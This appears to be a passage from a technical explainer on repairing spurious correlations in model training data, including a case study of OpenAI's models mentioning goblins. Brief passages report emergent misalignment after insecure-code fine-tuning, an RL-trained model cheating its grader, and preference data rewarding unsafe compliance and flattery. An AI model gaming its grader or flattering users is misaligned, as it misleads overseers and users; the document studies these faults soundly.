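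The smallest group in Waterbirds is the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. Subsampling keeps 56 pictures from each of the four groups, or 224 of the 4,795 in total. Reweighting keeps all 4,795, but each waterbird on land counts about as much as 62 landbirds on land.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that balancing a dataset by discarding 95% of it works about as well as more elaborate training methods. They compared balancing with two such methods. The first, from Sagawa and colleagues, trains on the loss of whichever group the model does worst on. The second, Just Train Twice, trains one network briefly to find the training examples it gets wrong, then trains a second network on data in which those examples appear many times. A briefly trained network probably relies on the shortcut, so its mistakes should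 mostly be counterexamples.

Each method was tried with 50 random combinations of settings, and five training runs for each. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. In the toxic comments task, the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

| Method | Group labels in training data | Waterbirds | Blond hair | MNLI | Toxic comments | Minutes per pass through the data |
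|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74 |
| Subsampling by label only | no | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 19 |
| Reweighting by label only | no | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 39 |
| Subsampling by group | yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 5 |
| Reweighting by group | yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 33 |
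| Training on the worst group's loss | yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 39 |

Averaged over the four tasks, subsampling by group reached 78.8% and training on the worst group's loss reached 80.5%. This difference comes entirely from MNLI. Subsampling averaged slightly higher on the other three tasks, and it took about an eighth of the time.

In the first row, ordinary training got a surprising 85.5% on the worst group in Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues had got 60.0%. The difference is probably due to how Idrissi and colleagues chose their settings. For every method, including ordinary training, they kept the settings and stopping point that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by between 10 and 24 points, depending on the method. They conclude that group labels matter more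 for choosing between trained models than for training them. A developer who can label only a few hundred examples should therefore probably label validation examples first.

It is less clear why balancing did so much worse on MNLI than training on the worst group's loss. The negation words occur in only 7% of the training pairs, so a model can't rely on them alone and has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling removes this mild correlation completely, but keeps only 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that losing the data hurt the model more than removing the correlation helped. They recommend balancing when a large majority of the examples contain the spurious feature.

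Balancing by label alone, through reweighting or subsampling, needs no group labels. Reweighting by label did better than ordinary training on all four tasks, but subsampling by label did worse on three. Idrissi and colleagues advise against subsampling by label because it can discard the few counterexamples. In Waterbirds, it would cut the 3,682 landbirds to 1,113 to match the number of waterbirds, leaving about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

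### When discarding works better than reweighting

Reweighting has the advantage of keeping every example, but its effect can fade during training because giving some examples more weight leaves the geometric skew in place.

Reweighting examples does not change a linear classifier's final boundary if the classifier trains for long enough without any penalty on large parameters, because only the examples nearest to the boundary determine where it lies. Subsampling removes some of those examples, so it can change the final boundary.

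This argument is a proof only for linear classifiers, but Idrissi and colleagues saw the same pattern in deep networks. With only a weak penalty and no early stopping, reweighting by group lost 12 points of worst-group accuracy, while subsampling by group lost 1.5. Reweighting often reached its best accuracy early in training and then got worse.

They recommend trying subsampling first, partly because it's fast, so a developer can test many more settings in the same time. Reweighting is better when the smallest group is so small that subsampling would leave too little data to learn the task. With reweighting, the developer has to monitor performance on the worst group and stop training before it declines.

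### Removing the hard examples that carry the feature

Subsampling discards examples at random. A developer could discard fewer by choosing the examples that most lead a model to learn the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim found that these are the examples that have both the spurious feature and a core feature that is hard to learn.

They measured difficulty by training a network for a few passes through the data and calculating its error on each example:

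$$\lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes, and $y$ is a list with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. With two classes, an example whose right class gets a probability of 0.9 has a difficulty of 0.14. If the right class gets 0.2, the difficulty is 1.13.

In their main experiment, they drew a vertical line on 100 pictures of one class in CIFAR-10, which is 2% of that class and 0.2% of the dataset. When they drew it on the easiest pictures, the network learned to use the line early in training but stopped relying on it as it learned to recognise the objects. When they drew it on the hardest pictures instead, the network never stopped relying on the line.

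Mulchandani and Kim repeated this with text. They removed every MNLI pair with a negation word, then added "never" to the end of 100 contradictions out of 191,504 pairs. The model's worst-group accuracy was 67.4% without the additions, 55.2% when the 100 pairs were the easiest ones, and 1.0% when they were the hardest. They conclude that easy examples do not contribute to the shortcut. The text experiment doesn't quite support that, since adding the word to the easiest pairs still lowered accuracy by 12 points, though adding it to the hardest pairs lowered it far more.

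This suggests that a developer who knows the spurious feature and which examples contain it could repair the data by removing the hardest of those examples. Mulchandani and Kim tested this by training a network to tell men from women in portraits of celebrities. Some of the men in the training data wore glasses and none of the women did, so the network tended to mistake women with glasses for men. Removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. That was 250 of 10,000 portraits, or 2.5%, by the counts in the paper's appendix, though the main text gives 1%. Removing the easiest 97% of the men with glasses brought no improvement.

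They also tried it on two standard datasets, where the correlation is much stronger:

| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.8% | 98.1% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| Training on the worst group's loss | 86.0% | 93.2% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| Removing hard examples with the feature | 90.9% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 81.1% |

The paper calls these results state of the art, although its own table shows that training on the worst group's loss does better on MNLI. The removals were also larger than in the test with glasses, ranging from 20% to 33% on MNLI and from 25% to 75% on Waterbirds.

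On Waterbirds, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from choosing hard examples to remove, because Mulchandani and Kim also cut the two classes to the same size, and Idrissi and colleagues reached 89.1% by subsampling at random. The MNLI result is better evidence that the choice matters, because removing the easiest examples with the feature did not help.

Removing hard examples is the best choice when the developer knows the spurious feature, can label it in the training data, and has too little data for subsampling. Without those labels, the developer can instead use the datamodel method D3M, but must first train about a hundred models.

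### Removing examples when nobody knows the feature

Mulchandani and Kim's method also has a version for shortcuts that no one has identified. It removes the same share of the hardest examples from every class, whatever features they contain. If the spurious feature is spread evenly over easy and hard examples, the hardest ones will include those from which the model learns the shortcut.

They tested this on the portraits with glasses and on Hard ImageNet, a set of photographs in 15 classes that all have a spurious feature. A network can mistake dog sleds for skis, for example, because both usually appear with snow, trees and people. In both tests, removing a small share of the hardest examples made the network rely less on the spurious feature, without any tuning of the training settings.

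The rule is dangerous when the correlation is strong. In Waterbirds, the background makes most pictures easy, including many in which the bird is hard to recognise, so the hardest pictures are largely waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Removing them would delete the counterexamples and strengthen the shortcut. In MNLI, too, almost half of the examples with the spurious feature are in the easiest quarter and only 15% are in the hardest. Mulchandani and Kim therefore use the rule only for weak correlations.

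Someone who doesn't know the spurious feature can't directly tell whether its correlation with the label is weak. An easy precaution is to look through some of the hardest examples before deleting them. If many are clear pictures of birds in unusual places, those are the examples to keep.

Other researchers have found similar problems with data pruning, which developers normally use to save computation. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) reports that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) points out that choosing a subset that better represents rare examples may require group labels, which usually don't exist. I would not use the rule without a validation set that can show whether the model got worse on some group.

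### Deleting examples from a model that has already seen them

All the removals so far took place before training. Deleting the examples afterwards and adjusting the existing model would take much less compute than retraining. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested two ways of doing this on three image datasets. One continued training without the examples for 70 passes through the data, as many as in the original training. The other used influence functions to estimate how the parameters would have differed without those examples. On all three datasets, the spurious correlation was about as strong afterwards as before.

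This is to be expected, because a model that has learned the shortcut already has a low loss on most of the remaining examples, so further training does little to make it unlearn the shortcut. Deleting examples stops the data from teaching the shortcut, but the remaining data may not contradict it.

Removing examples therefore also requires retraining the model from a point before it saw them. If the model learned the shortcut during supervised fine-tuning, that means going back to the base model and repeating all of post-training.

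### Adding cases where the behaviour is wrong

Language models often learn a behaviour that is right in some contexts and also apply it where it is wrong. Deleting the examples of the behaviour might remove it altogether, when the developer only wants to limit it to the right contexts.

Tülu 3's tendency to deny true statements about inventions is an example of this. Its training data include a dataset called coconot, with about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of them ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and each is paired with a response that corrects the error. These prompts are about one in 3,800 of the supervised fine-tuning prompts, and they were enough to make the model deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

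All 250 responses are correct, but the data contain too few questions of the same form about real inventions, so the rules "deny the invention if it is false" and "deny the invention" fit the examples equally well.

Murray and colleagues trained a series of models, varying the number of false inventions in the training data and the number of added, properly answered questions about true ones. Removing false cases and adding true ones both made the models deny true inventions less often. Every model still rejected false claims more than 90% of the time, so neither repair did much harm to the intended behaviour.

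They also trained models without any of coconot, and these were less inclined to contradict the user in general, even when the researchers put the false inventions back in. So the denials came partly from the 250 prompts and partly from thousands of others that taught the model to push back on unrelated subjects. Deleting only the 250 obvious examples would have left this second influence in place, but deleting the whole dataset would also have removed the training against flattery and false premises.

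Adding true cases is the better repair here, because the model can learn from them where the behaviour should stop. The developer needs to know what the contrasting cases look like and have correct answers for them, which is easy for famous inventions and harder for topics such as borderline medical questions. A few hundred examples can be enough if a few hundred caused the original fault.

These experiments covered supervised fine-tuning but not the full reinforcement learning that normally follows. Tülu 3's habits sometimes grew and sometimes shrank in the later stages, so a developer would have to test such a repair again at the end of post-training.

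### Rewriting the examples

In other cases the examples are useful but contain something the model shouldn't copy. The two-part maths problems that taught Tülu 3 to write "I hope it is correct" make up over a tenth of its fine-tuning prompts, so removing them would be a large loss. In their ablation, Murray and colleagues deleted only the phrase from the answers, which stopped the model from using it.

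This is one of the easiest repairs because it takes only a text search, loses no examples and needs no group labels. However, a partial clean-up only partly fixes the problem, because the model's use of the phrase varies with how common the phrase is in the data.

Deletion works only if the unwanted part can be separated from the rest of the text. If negation words predict contradictions, deleting those words would change what the sentences mean. The usual approach in such cases is counterfactually augmented data, which Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020). They asked paid workers to edit texts just enough to change the correct label. A worker might turn a positive film review into a negative one while keeping the film, length and style the same. The model then trains on both the original and edited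 versions.

The method's main advantage is that the editor only has to understand the core feature. Everything else in the review now appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts the label, even if nobody suspected that it did. Balancing has this effect only for features that someone has annotated.

In Waterbirds, the simplest equivalent would be to add a copy of every picture with the bird pasted onto the opposite kind of background. This changes the spurious feature and keeps the label, so it requires knowing that the background is the problem. The result would be 9,590 pictures, with 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds on each kind of background. The background would no longer be correlated with the type of bird, and the new pictures would also reduce the geometric skew.

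Writing good edits used to take people many hours. Language models can now do much of this work, but at the error rate Ravuru and Srivastava found in their audit, about six in every hundred edits would add a wrong label to the training data. If editors usually make a review negative by inserting "not", that word also becomes a new spurious feature, much as "never" did in the contradictions.

Rewriting is worth the effort when examples are scarce or expensive to collect and the correct edit is clear. It is also the natural choice when the data contains no counterexamples to the spurious correlation, because reweighting and subsampling both need some.

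### When the data cannot be repaired

Sometimes the unwanted feature appears in every example. In the insecure-code data of Betley and colleagues, every response contains a security flaw that the user isn't told about. The developer can't rebalance the data because no examples lack the feature, and deleting the examples that have it would leave none for the task. In other cases the developer can't retrain the model or doesn't have the data.

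#### Blocking one direction during fine-tuning

GRASP, a method from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, changes the fine-tuning rather than the data. It doesn't require labels or a guess about what the unwanted feature is. It works with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that keeps the model's original weight matrices and learns a small correction to each.

1. Fine-tune the model on the data in the ordinary way, including the fault.
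2. Break each correction down into simple patterns, and take the strongest. Such a pattern responds to one direction $v$ in the input to that part of the model and writes one direction $u$ to its output.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original. At every training step, subtract from each gradient $g$ the part that lies along the pattern:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, u v^\top \rangle\, u v^\top$$

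The model keeps whatever it already knew along that direction, but fine-tuning can hardly add to it. The cost is a second fine-tuning run.

The reasoning is that an unwanted trait, such as a malicious persona, pushes the model the same way on every example, while a varied task pushes it in many different ways, so the strongest shared pattern should be the trait. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove a precise version of this, assuming among other things that the original model predicts the trait less well than the task. But if the task were simple and uniform, the strongest pattern could be the task, and GRASP would block what the developer wanted to teach. The researchers suggest inspecting the pattern before deciding whether to remove it.

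After ordinary fine-tuning on the insecure-code data, 59.1% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were misaligned (4.0% with incoherent answers left out). With GRASP, none were, but the model still wrote vulnerable code on 92.3% of the test prompts, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.9% before any fine-tuning. When the researchers instead used a pattern derived from labelled answers, misalignment returned with longer training.

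GRASP's effect was less complete on smaller models. In one trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced the rate of misaligned answers on other subjects from 2.7% to 0.5%.

They also fine-tuned a model on financial discussions from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. Its chance of giving a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 33.6% to 47.3% without GRASP and to 39.7% with it. The financial content of its answers scored 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning, 0.77 after fine-tuning without GRASP and 0.99 with it, so on that measure it would have been better not to use the data.

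#### Unlearning an association

Models that answer questions about pictures sometimes report an object that isn't there because it usually appears in that kind of scene. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes PURGE, a method for this problem that works on the trained model.

PURGE builds a set of examples to retain and a set to forget. One way is to cut each picture in two, so that the object alone goes into the first set and the background alone into the second. Another sorts pictures by whether the model was right about the object. A third retains pictures that show the object without its usual surroundings, and forgets pictures of those surroundings without the object. Further training then lowers a combined loss, which in its simplest form is

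$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \log P_\theta(y_r \mid x_r) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \log P_\theta(y_f \mid x_f)$$

Here $x$ is the picture with its question. The first term makes the right answers $y_r$ more likely, the second makes the unwanted answers $y_f$ less likely, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The simplest form can damage the model because nothing keeps it close to its earlier state, so the paper also tests two variants that compare the new model with the old one.

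PURGE differs from deleting examples after training, which had little effect, because it trains the model against the association. Pictures of the usual surroundings without the object are counterexamples, so the method is much like adding data. Across three vision-language models and CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with text, the paper reports consistently fewer invented objects and fewer errors from spurious correlations. Overall performance held up or improved in most tests, but not all. PURGE suits a developer who has the model's parameters but can't repeat its training.

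#### Editing the input at test time

Someone who only uses a model can't change either its data or its parameters. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, carry the idea of counterfactually augmented data over to this situation. A second language model rewrites each input once for every value of the spurious feature, and the user averages the original model's answers:

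$$f(x) = \sum_{s} w_s\, M(\tau(x, s))$$

Here $\tau(x,s)$ is the text rewritten so that the feature has the value $s$, $M$ is the model's predicted probability of the label, and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. If the model predicts a person's occupation from a biography and the shortcut is gender, the model processes a male and a female version of every biography. The average no longer depends on which version the user started with, provided the edits change nothing else.

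Equal weights are the simplest choice, but they distort the probabilities. Suppose 88% of the surgeons in the training data are men and 88% of the nurses are women. The job description in one biography alone makes it 88% likely that the person is a surgeon. A model that has learned the shortcut would give 98% for the male version and 50% for the female one, so averaging them with equal weights gives 74% instead of 88%. Matton and colleagues prove that, in their model of how shortcuts arise, equal weights still rank the biographies in the right order. The averages can therefore be used to pick the most likely surgeons, but not when the user needs accurate percentages.

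They also show how to estimate better weights from the probability that the model assigns to each rewritten text, and give checks for when to use equal weights instead. On two text classification tasks with six language models, the combined method did better than other corrections at test time and often performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on balanced data.

The user has to know the spurious feature and all its values. Every input also needs several rewrites and several answers, so a developer with access to the training data would normally do better to repair the data once.

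### The repairs compared

| Repair | What the developer needs to know | Main cost | Prefer it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling by group | the feature, labelled in the training data | most of the data | one strong correlation dominates and the smallest group is large enough |
| Reweighting by group | the same | careful tuning and early stopping | subsampling would leave too little data |
| Removing hard examples with the feature | the same, plus a difficulty score | a short extra training run | data are limited but labelled |
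| Removing the hardest examples overall | that the correlation is weak | may delete the counterexamples | nobody knows the feature and a validation set can catch mistakes |
| Adding contrasting cases | where the behaviour should stop | writing correct examples | the behaviour is right in some contexts |
| Rewriting examples | the unwanted part, or the core feature | editing and checking | the examples are valuable or there are no counterexamples |
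| GRASP | that the trait is shared and the task varied | a second fine-tuning run | the trait runs through all the data |
| PURGE | the object and its usual surroundings | building two sets, further training | retraining from the start is impossible |
| Edits at test time | the feature and its values | several model calls per input | the user has no access to the data or parameters |

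## How OpenAI traced its models' talk of goblins and tried to remove it

In 2026, OpenAI combined several repairs after noticing that its models kept mentioning goblins and other creatures. The models used the creatures as metaphors, often for something that wasn't working, as in this example from Generative AI for Curious People's *Goblins*: "There's probably a little gremlin in your codebase." The main source on the case is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026.

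OpenAI wanted one of ChatGPT's optional personalities to sound playful, and creature words happened to be common in playful answers. The spurious feature was therefore in the model's responses, and the problem started with a reward signal, not a dataset.

### Counting two words

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked that the check include both words. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

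A rise of 175% means the word appeared 2.75 times as often as before. OpenAI gives only relative changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the word originally appeared in one answer in a million or one in a thousand. The company did not find the numbers alarming at the time. No test score had dropped and no training metric had jumped, and OpenAI counted the words only because someone had noticed them by chance.

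The habit is probably older than GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a blog post based on one user's own chats, dates the first "gremlin", from GPT-4o, to November 2024 and the first "goblin" to March 2025. The blogger noticed the words mainly in casual conversation and suspected they came from Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves goblins. One person's chats can't show how common the words were, but they show that GPT-5.1's training didn't introduce "gremlin". OpenAI also says the pattern may have started earlier.

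### Where the goblins clustered

GPT-5.4 brought a much larger rise in March 2026, and OpenAI looked again. ChatGPT users could choose between several personalities, each of which added its own system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate of everything else:

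$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls this argument reasonable but not enough, since internet culture still provides the vocabulary. A prompt that asks for playfulness would bring out playful slang even in a model never rewarded for it. The clustering helped OpenAI decide where to look, but it didn't establish a cause.

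Another idea, from a commenter in the online discussion *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, is that a model that writes explanations might favour "goblin" because it is a compact way to say that something has hidden complexity and behaves unpredictably. That could explain why the word suits talk about software, but not why one personality used it so much more than the others.

The change between model versions is more informative. Learn AI Repeat's *ChatGPT Goblins*, a newsletter, gives these figures for GPT-5.4 compared with GPT-5.2:

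| Personality | Change in creature mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | decline |

If the Nerdy prompt stayed the same between the two versions, it can't account for a fortyfold rise, so something in training must have changed.

### A reward that favoured creatures

OpenAI suspected the part of reinforcement learning that teaches models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses that the model had written during this training. For each task, the audit set responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" against responses to the same task without either word, and checked how each reward signal had scored them. In effect, it calculated an uplift for every dataset:

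$$u = \bar R_{\text{with creature}} - \bar R_{\text{without creature}}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average reward. The signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, with a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets. That figure is a share of datasets, not the share of cases in which the goblin answer won, and OpenAI doesn't say how large the uplift was in any dataset.

The audit compared responses to the same task, so the result can't be due to creature words turning up mostly in tasks with high scores. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words themselves. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Changing "little goblin" to "small problem" and scoring the answer again would separate the effect of the words from that of the playful tone, but OpenAI doesn't report any test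 of this kind.

Either way, the reward would make the word more common, because reinforcement learning makes a high-scoring response more likely as a whole, including words that didn't earn the score. But the difference matters for the repair, because if playfulness earned the score, a new reward for playfulness could bring the creatures back.

A simplified model shows how such a tic can grow almost unnoticed. Suppose the model uses a creature word with probability $p$, and a single parameter $\theta$ controls this probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The push that the average reward exerts on $\theta$ is then

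$$p\,(1-p)\,u$$

If one response in a thousand contains the word, the push is about $0.001u$. If one in ten does, the push is $0.09u$, ninety times as strong. The model has to write the word before training can reward it, so a rare word gains slowly at first and faster later. This may partly explain why the goblins looked like a curiosity in November and a nuisance by March.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

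The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Two rates can rise by the same proportion and still differ greatly in size. If the rate under the Nerdy prompt doubled from one answer in 100, the rate without it might have doubled from one in 10,000. But the second rate shouldn't have risen at all if the model had learned to use the word only under that prompt. The figures for the released models don't fit this pattern as well, because use of the word rose fortyfold under the Nerdy personality and by 64% under the default one. The difference may arise because one comparison follows a model through training and the other compares two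 finished models, but OpenAI doesn't discuss it.

OpenAI also describes a second way for the habit to spread, through the reuse of a model's own responses as training data. It sets this out as a feedback loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the responses it writes during reinforcement learning.
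4. Some of those responses go into the data for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on them makes the model still more likely to use the word.

The fourth step matters most for the data. During reinforcement learning, mentioning a goblin raises the score only under the Nerdy prompt. Once a response that mentions a goblin is in the fine-tuning data, training makes such mentions more likely, regardless of why the goblin appeared. If the example doesn't include the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to mention goblins in ordinary answers. The next model then starts reinforcement learning already using creature words more often, so the reward has more of them to reinforce.

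OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It doesn't say how many it found, what share of the data they made up, or how many an earlier model had written. The evidence for the last two steps is therefore weaker than for the first three.

A developer who screened only the original datasets could have missed this shortcut, because the correlation began in the reward and reached the data later. Filtering the data without removing the reward would have left the source of the correlation in place.

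### The repair, and a model that came too early

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words.

Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped as soon as OpenAI retired the personality, as one would expect if two thirds of them came from a prompt that users could no longer select. Retiring it changed only the prompts the model received and left the model itself the same. The other two measures could help only models that OpenAI had yet to train.

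GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality, but it still used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI left Nerdy out of the comparison. This is the clearest evidence in OpenAI's account that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the creatures immediately. According to Charter 97's *OpenAI объяснила, откуда в ChatGPT взялись «гоблины»* (2026), a senior employee asked for a drawing of a unicorn and got a goblin with a horn.

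OpenAI responded by adding an instruction to Codex's developer prompt, the equivalent of a system prompt. The instruction, reproduced in Willison (2026), forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". According to Random Chaos's summary of an Ars Technica report, the ban appears twice in the instructions for GPT-5.5 but not in those for earlier models in the same file.

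An instruction like this takes minutes to write and needs no retraining, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged and works only when the prompt includes it. Arena, a service that compares models on its own traffic, has no such instruction, and its operators reported in late April that they could watch GPT-5.5 "run free". OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban by deleting every line of the instructions that contains "goblins".

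### Why the frogs could stay

OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics. But most uses of "frog" were legitimate. People ask about frogs when they need help with biology homework, children's stories or their gardens, and a good answer has to contain the word.

A filter that deletes every example containing a listed word removes examples about real frogs along with frog metaphors. This hardly matters for "goblin", because few users ask about goblins and the developer loses little beyond some examples about folklore and fantasy games. For "frog", most of the deleted examples would be good ones, and the model might get worse at answering questions about frogs. "Troll" is harder, because it was one of the tic words but is also the ordinary name for someone who provokes people online.

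The useful measure is the share of a word's uses that the prompt doesn't call for. To estimate it, a person or another language model has to read a sample of examples with their prompts, because a word count alone doesn't show which uses were called for. A filter could then remove only the examples in which the creature is irrelevant to the request. The Codex instruction likewise makes an exception for relevant creatures. OpenAI doesn't say whether its filter worked this way or simply matched words.

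If the reward favoured whimsical metaphors in general, the data may also contain some that mention no creatures, and a filter for creature words would miss them.

### What outsiders could test

Outsiders had trouble reproducing the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests of five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with ten answers to each prompt. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 also didn't mention goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The author took this as evidence that training on human feedback hadn't caused the habit, but added a line conceding the point when OpenAI published its account.

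The tests were too small and too direct to support that conclusion. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, a set of ten answers will contain none about 90% of the time. The prompts also asked for single words or a topic, but the models' habit was to use goblins as metaphors in answers about other subjects. One commenter on the post, whose settings asked for a wry sense of humour, reported that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in every other reply, but only after the commenter had told it that they liked goblins.

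OpenAI published no ablation of the reward or of the creature-word examples, and its explanation leaves out what happens inside the model.

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, who took up the goblin case with small open models. They collected answers that all mentioned a goblin and fine-tuned models on them under different system prompts. Then they measured how often the models mentioned goblins under the training prompt and under others:

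| Training | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Three other prompts (average) | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| The same three, after goblin training with no system prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit also stayed mostly confined to that prompt, where it was 61.9 percentage points more common than under the others. Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that a default persona influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. In their account, training under a generic prompt changes the default persona, so the habit spreads, while training under an unusual prompt mostly changes a persona specific to that prompt.

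The last row resembles OpenAI's feedback loop, in which goblins first get into ordinary training data and Nerdy training then adds more. Most of the spread to other prompts in that row came from the first round, which alone produced goblins in 46.4% of answers under those prompts. Reusing responses in fine-tuning data may therefore have mattered more than direct transfer from the Nerdy prompt.

But the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, while the habit in OpenAI's models began in reinforcement learning, which may spread habits more easily. In a separate test by the same team, a model trained by reinforcement learning under a programmer's prompt cheated its grader in 49.8% of answers with that prompt and in 41.8% with no system prompt.

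The team also tested a way to keep a habit within its prompt. They added a penalty to the loss for any change in how the model answers without a system prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $f_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, $f_\theta$ is the model during it, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much their probabilities for a response differ. With the penalty, Qwen3-4B still mentioned goblins in 61.0% of answers under "You are a helpful assistant", but in only 4.5% under other prompts, down from 39.4% without it. A developer who wants one playful personality could use such a penalty without having to guess which words the personality will pick up.

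The most direct way to check OpenAI's repair would be to test a model that it trained from the start without the reward and on the filtered data. OpenAI's account and the tests on LessWrong both stop at GPT-5.5, so neither gives figures for such a model. The test should leave out the instruction about creatures and include casual and playful prompts.

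## How a repair fails, and the checks that show it

After changing the data, a developer usually repeats the test that exposed the fault. A better score shows that the model has stopped failing in that way. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out, it doesn't show that the model now relies on features relevant to the task. The model may now rely on another shortcut that nobody has tested for.

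### Removing too few of the examples

A filter can fail because the model also learned the behaviour from examples the filter missed, perhaps in an earlier stage of training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe such a failure in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 with SFT and then DPO on Dolci, the post-training data for Ai2's OLMo 3 models.

Before the DPO stage, they tried to predict what the preference pairs would teach. They described every prompt and response by the features of a sparse autoencoder and grouped features that tend to be active together. For a group of prompts $k$ and a group of response features $m$, they then calculated

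$$\Delta_{k,m} = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{i \in S_k} u_{i,m} \;-\; \frac{1}{N-|S_k|}\sum_{i \notin S_k} u_{i,m}$$

Here $u_{i,m}$ is how much more strongly the preferred response in pair $i$ shows the features than the rejected one, $S_k$ is the set of the $|S_k|$ pairs whose prompts fit group $k$ best, and $N$ is the total number of pairs. A large positive value suggests that DPO will make the model show these features more on such prompts. A second analysis instead starts from a group of response features and searches for the parts of the dataset where the preferred responses show them unusually often.

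A comparison of the model before and after DPO showed that the second analysis had predicted the changes very well ($R^2 = 0.9$) and the first moderately well ($R^2 = 0.58$). A group of prompts often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

The analyses found preference pairs that favoured complying with unsafe requests, flattering users who asked about physics, inventing links to help with sensitive topics, and writing fan fiction on taboo subjects. Bhalla and colleagues removed the fan fiction pairs by searching for typical text patterns, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They then adapted the analysis to the SFT data and found a much larger cluster of the same kind of fan fiction.

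So the model had learned the behaviour before it saw any preference pairs. The researchers argue that other DPO pairs, which favoured fan fiction in general, then strengthened the taboo kind too. Testing this would require removing the SFT cluster as well and repeating both stages.

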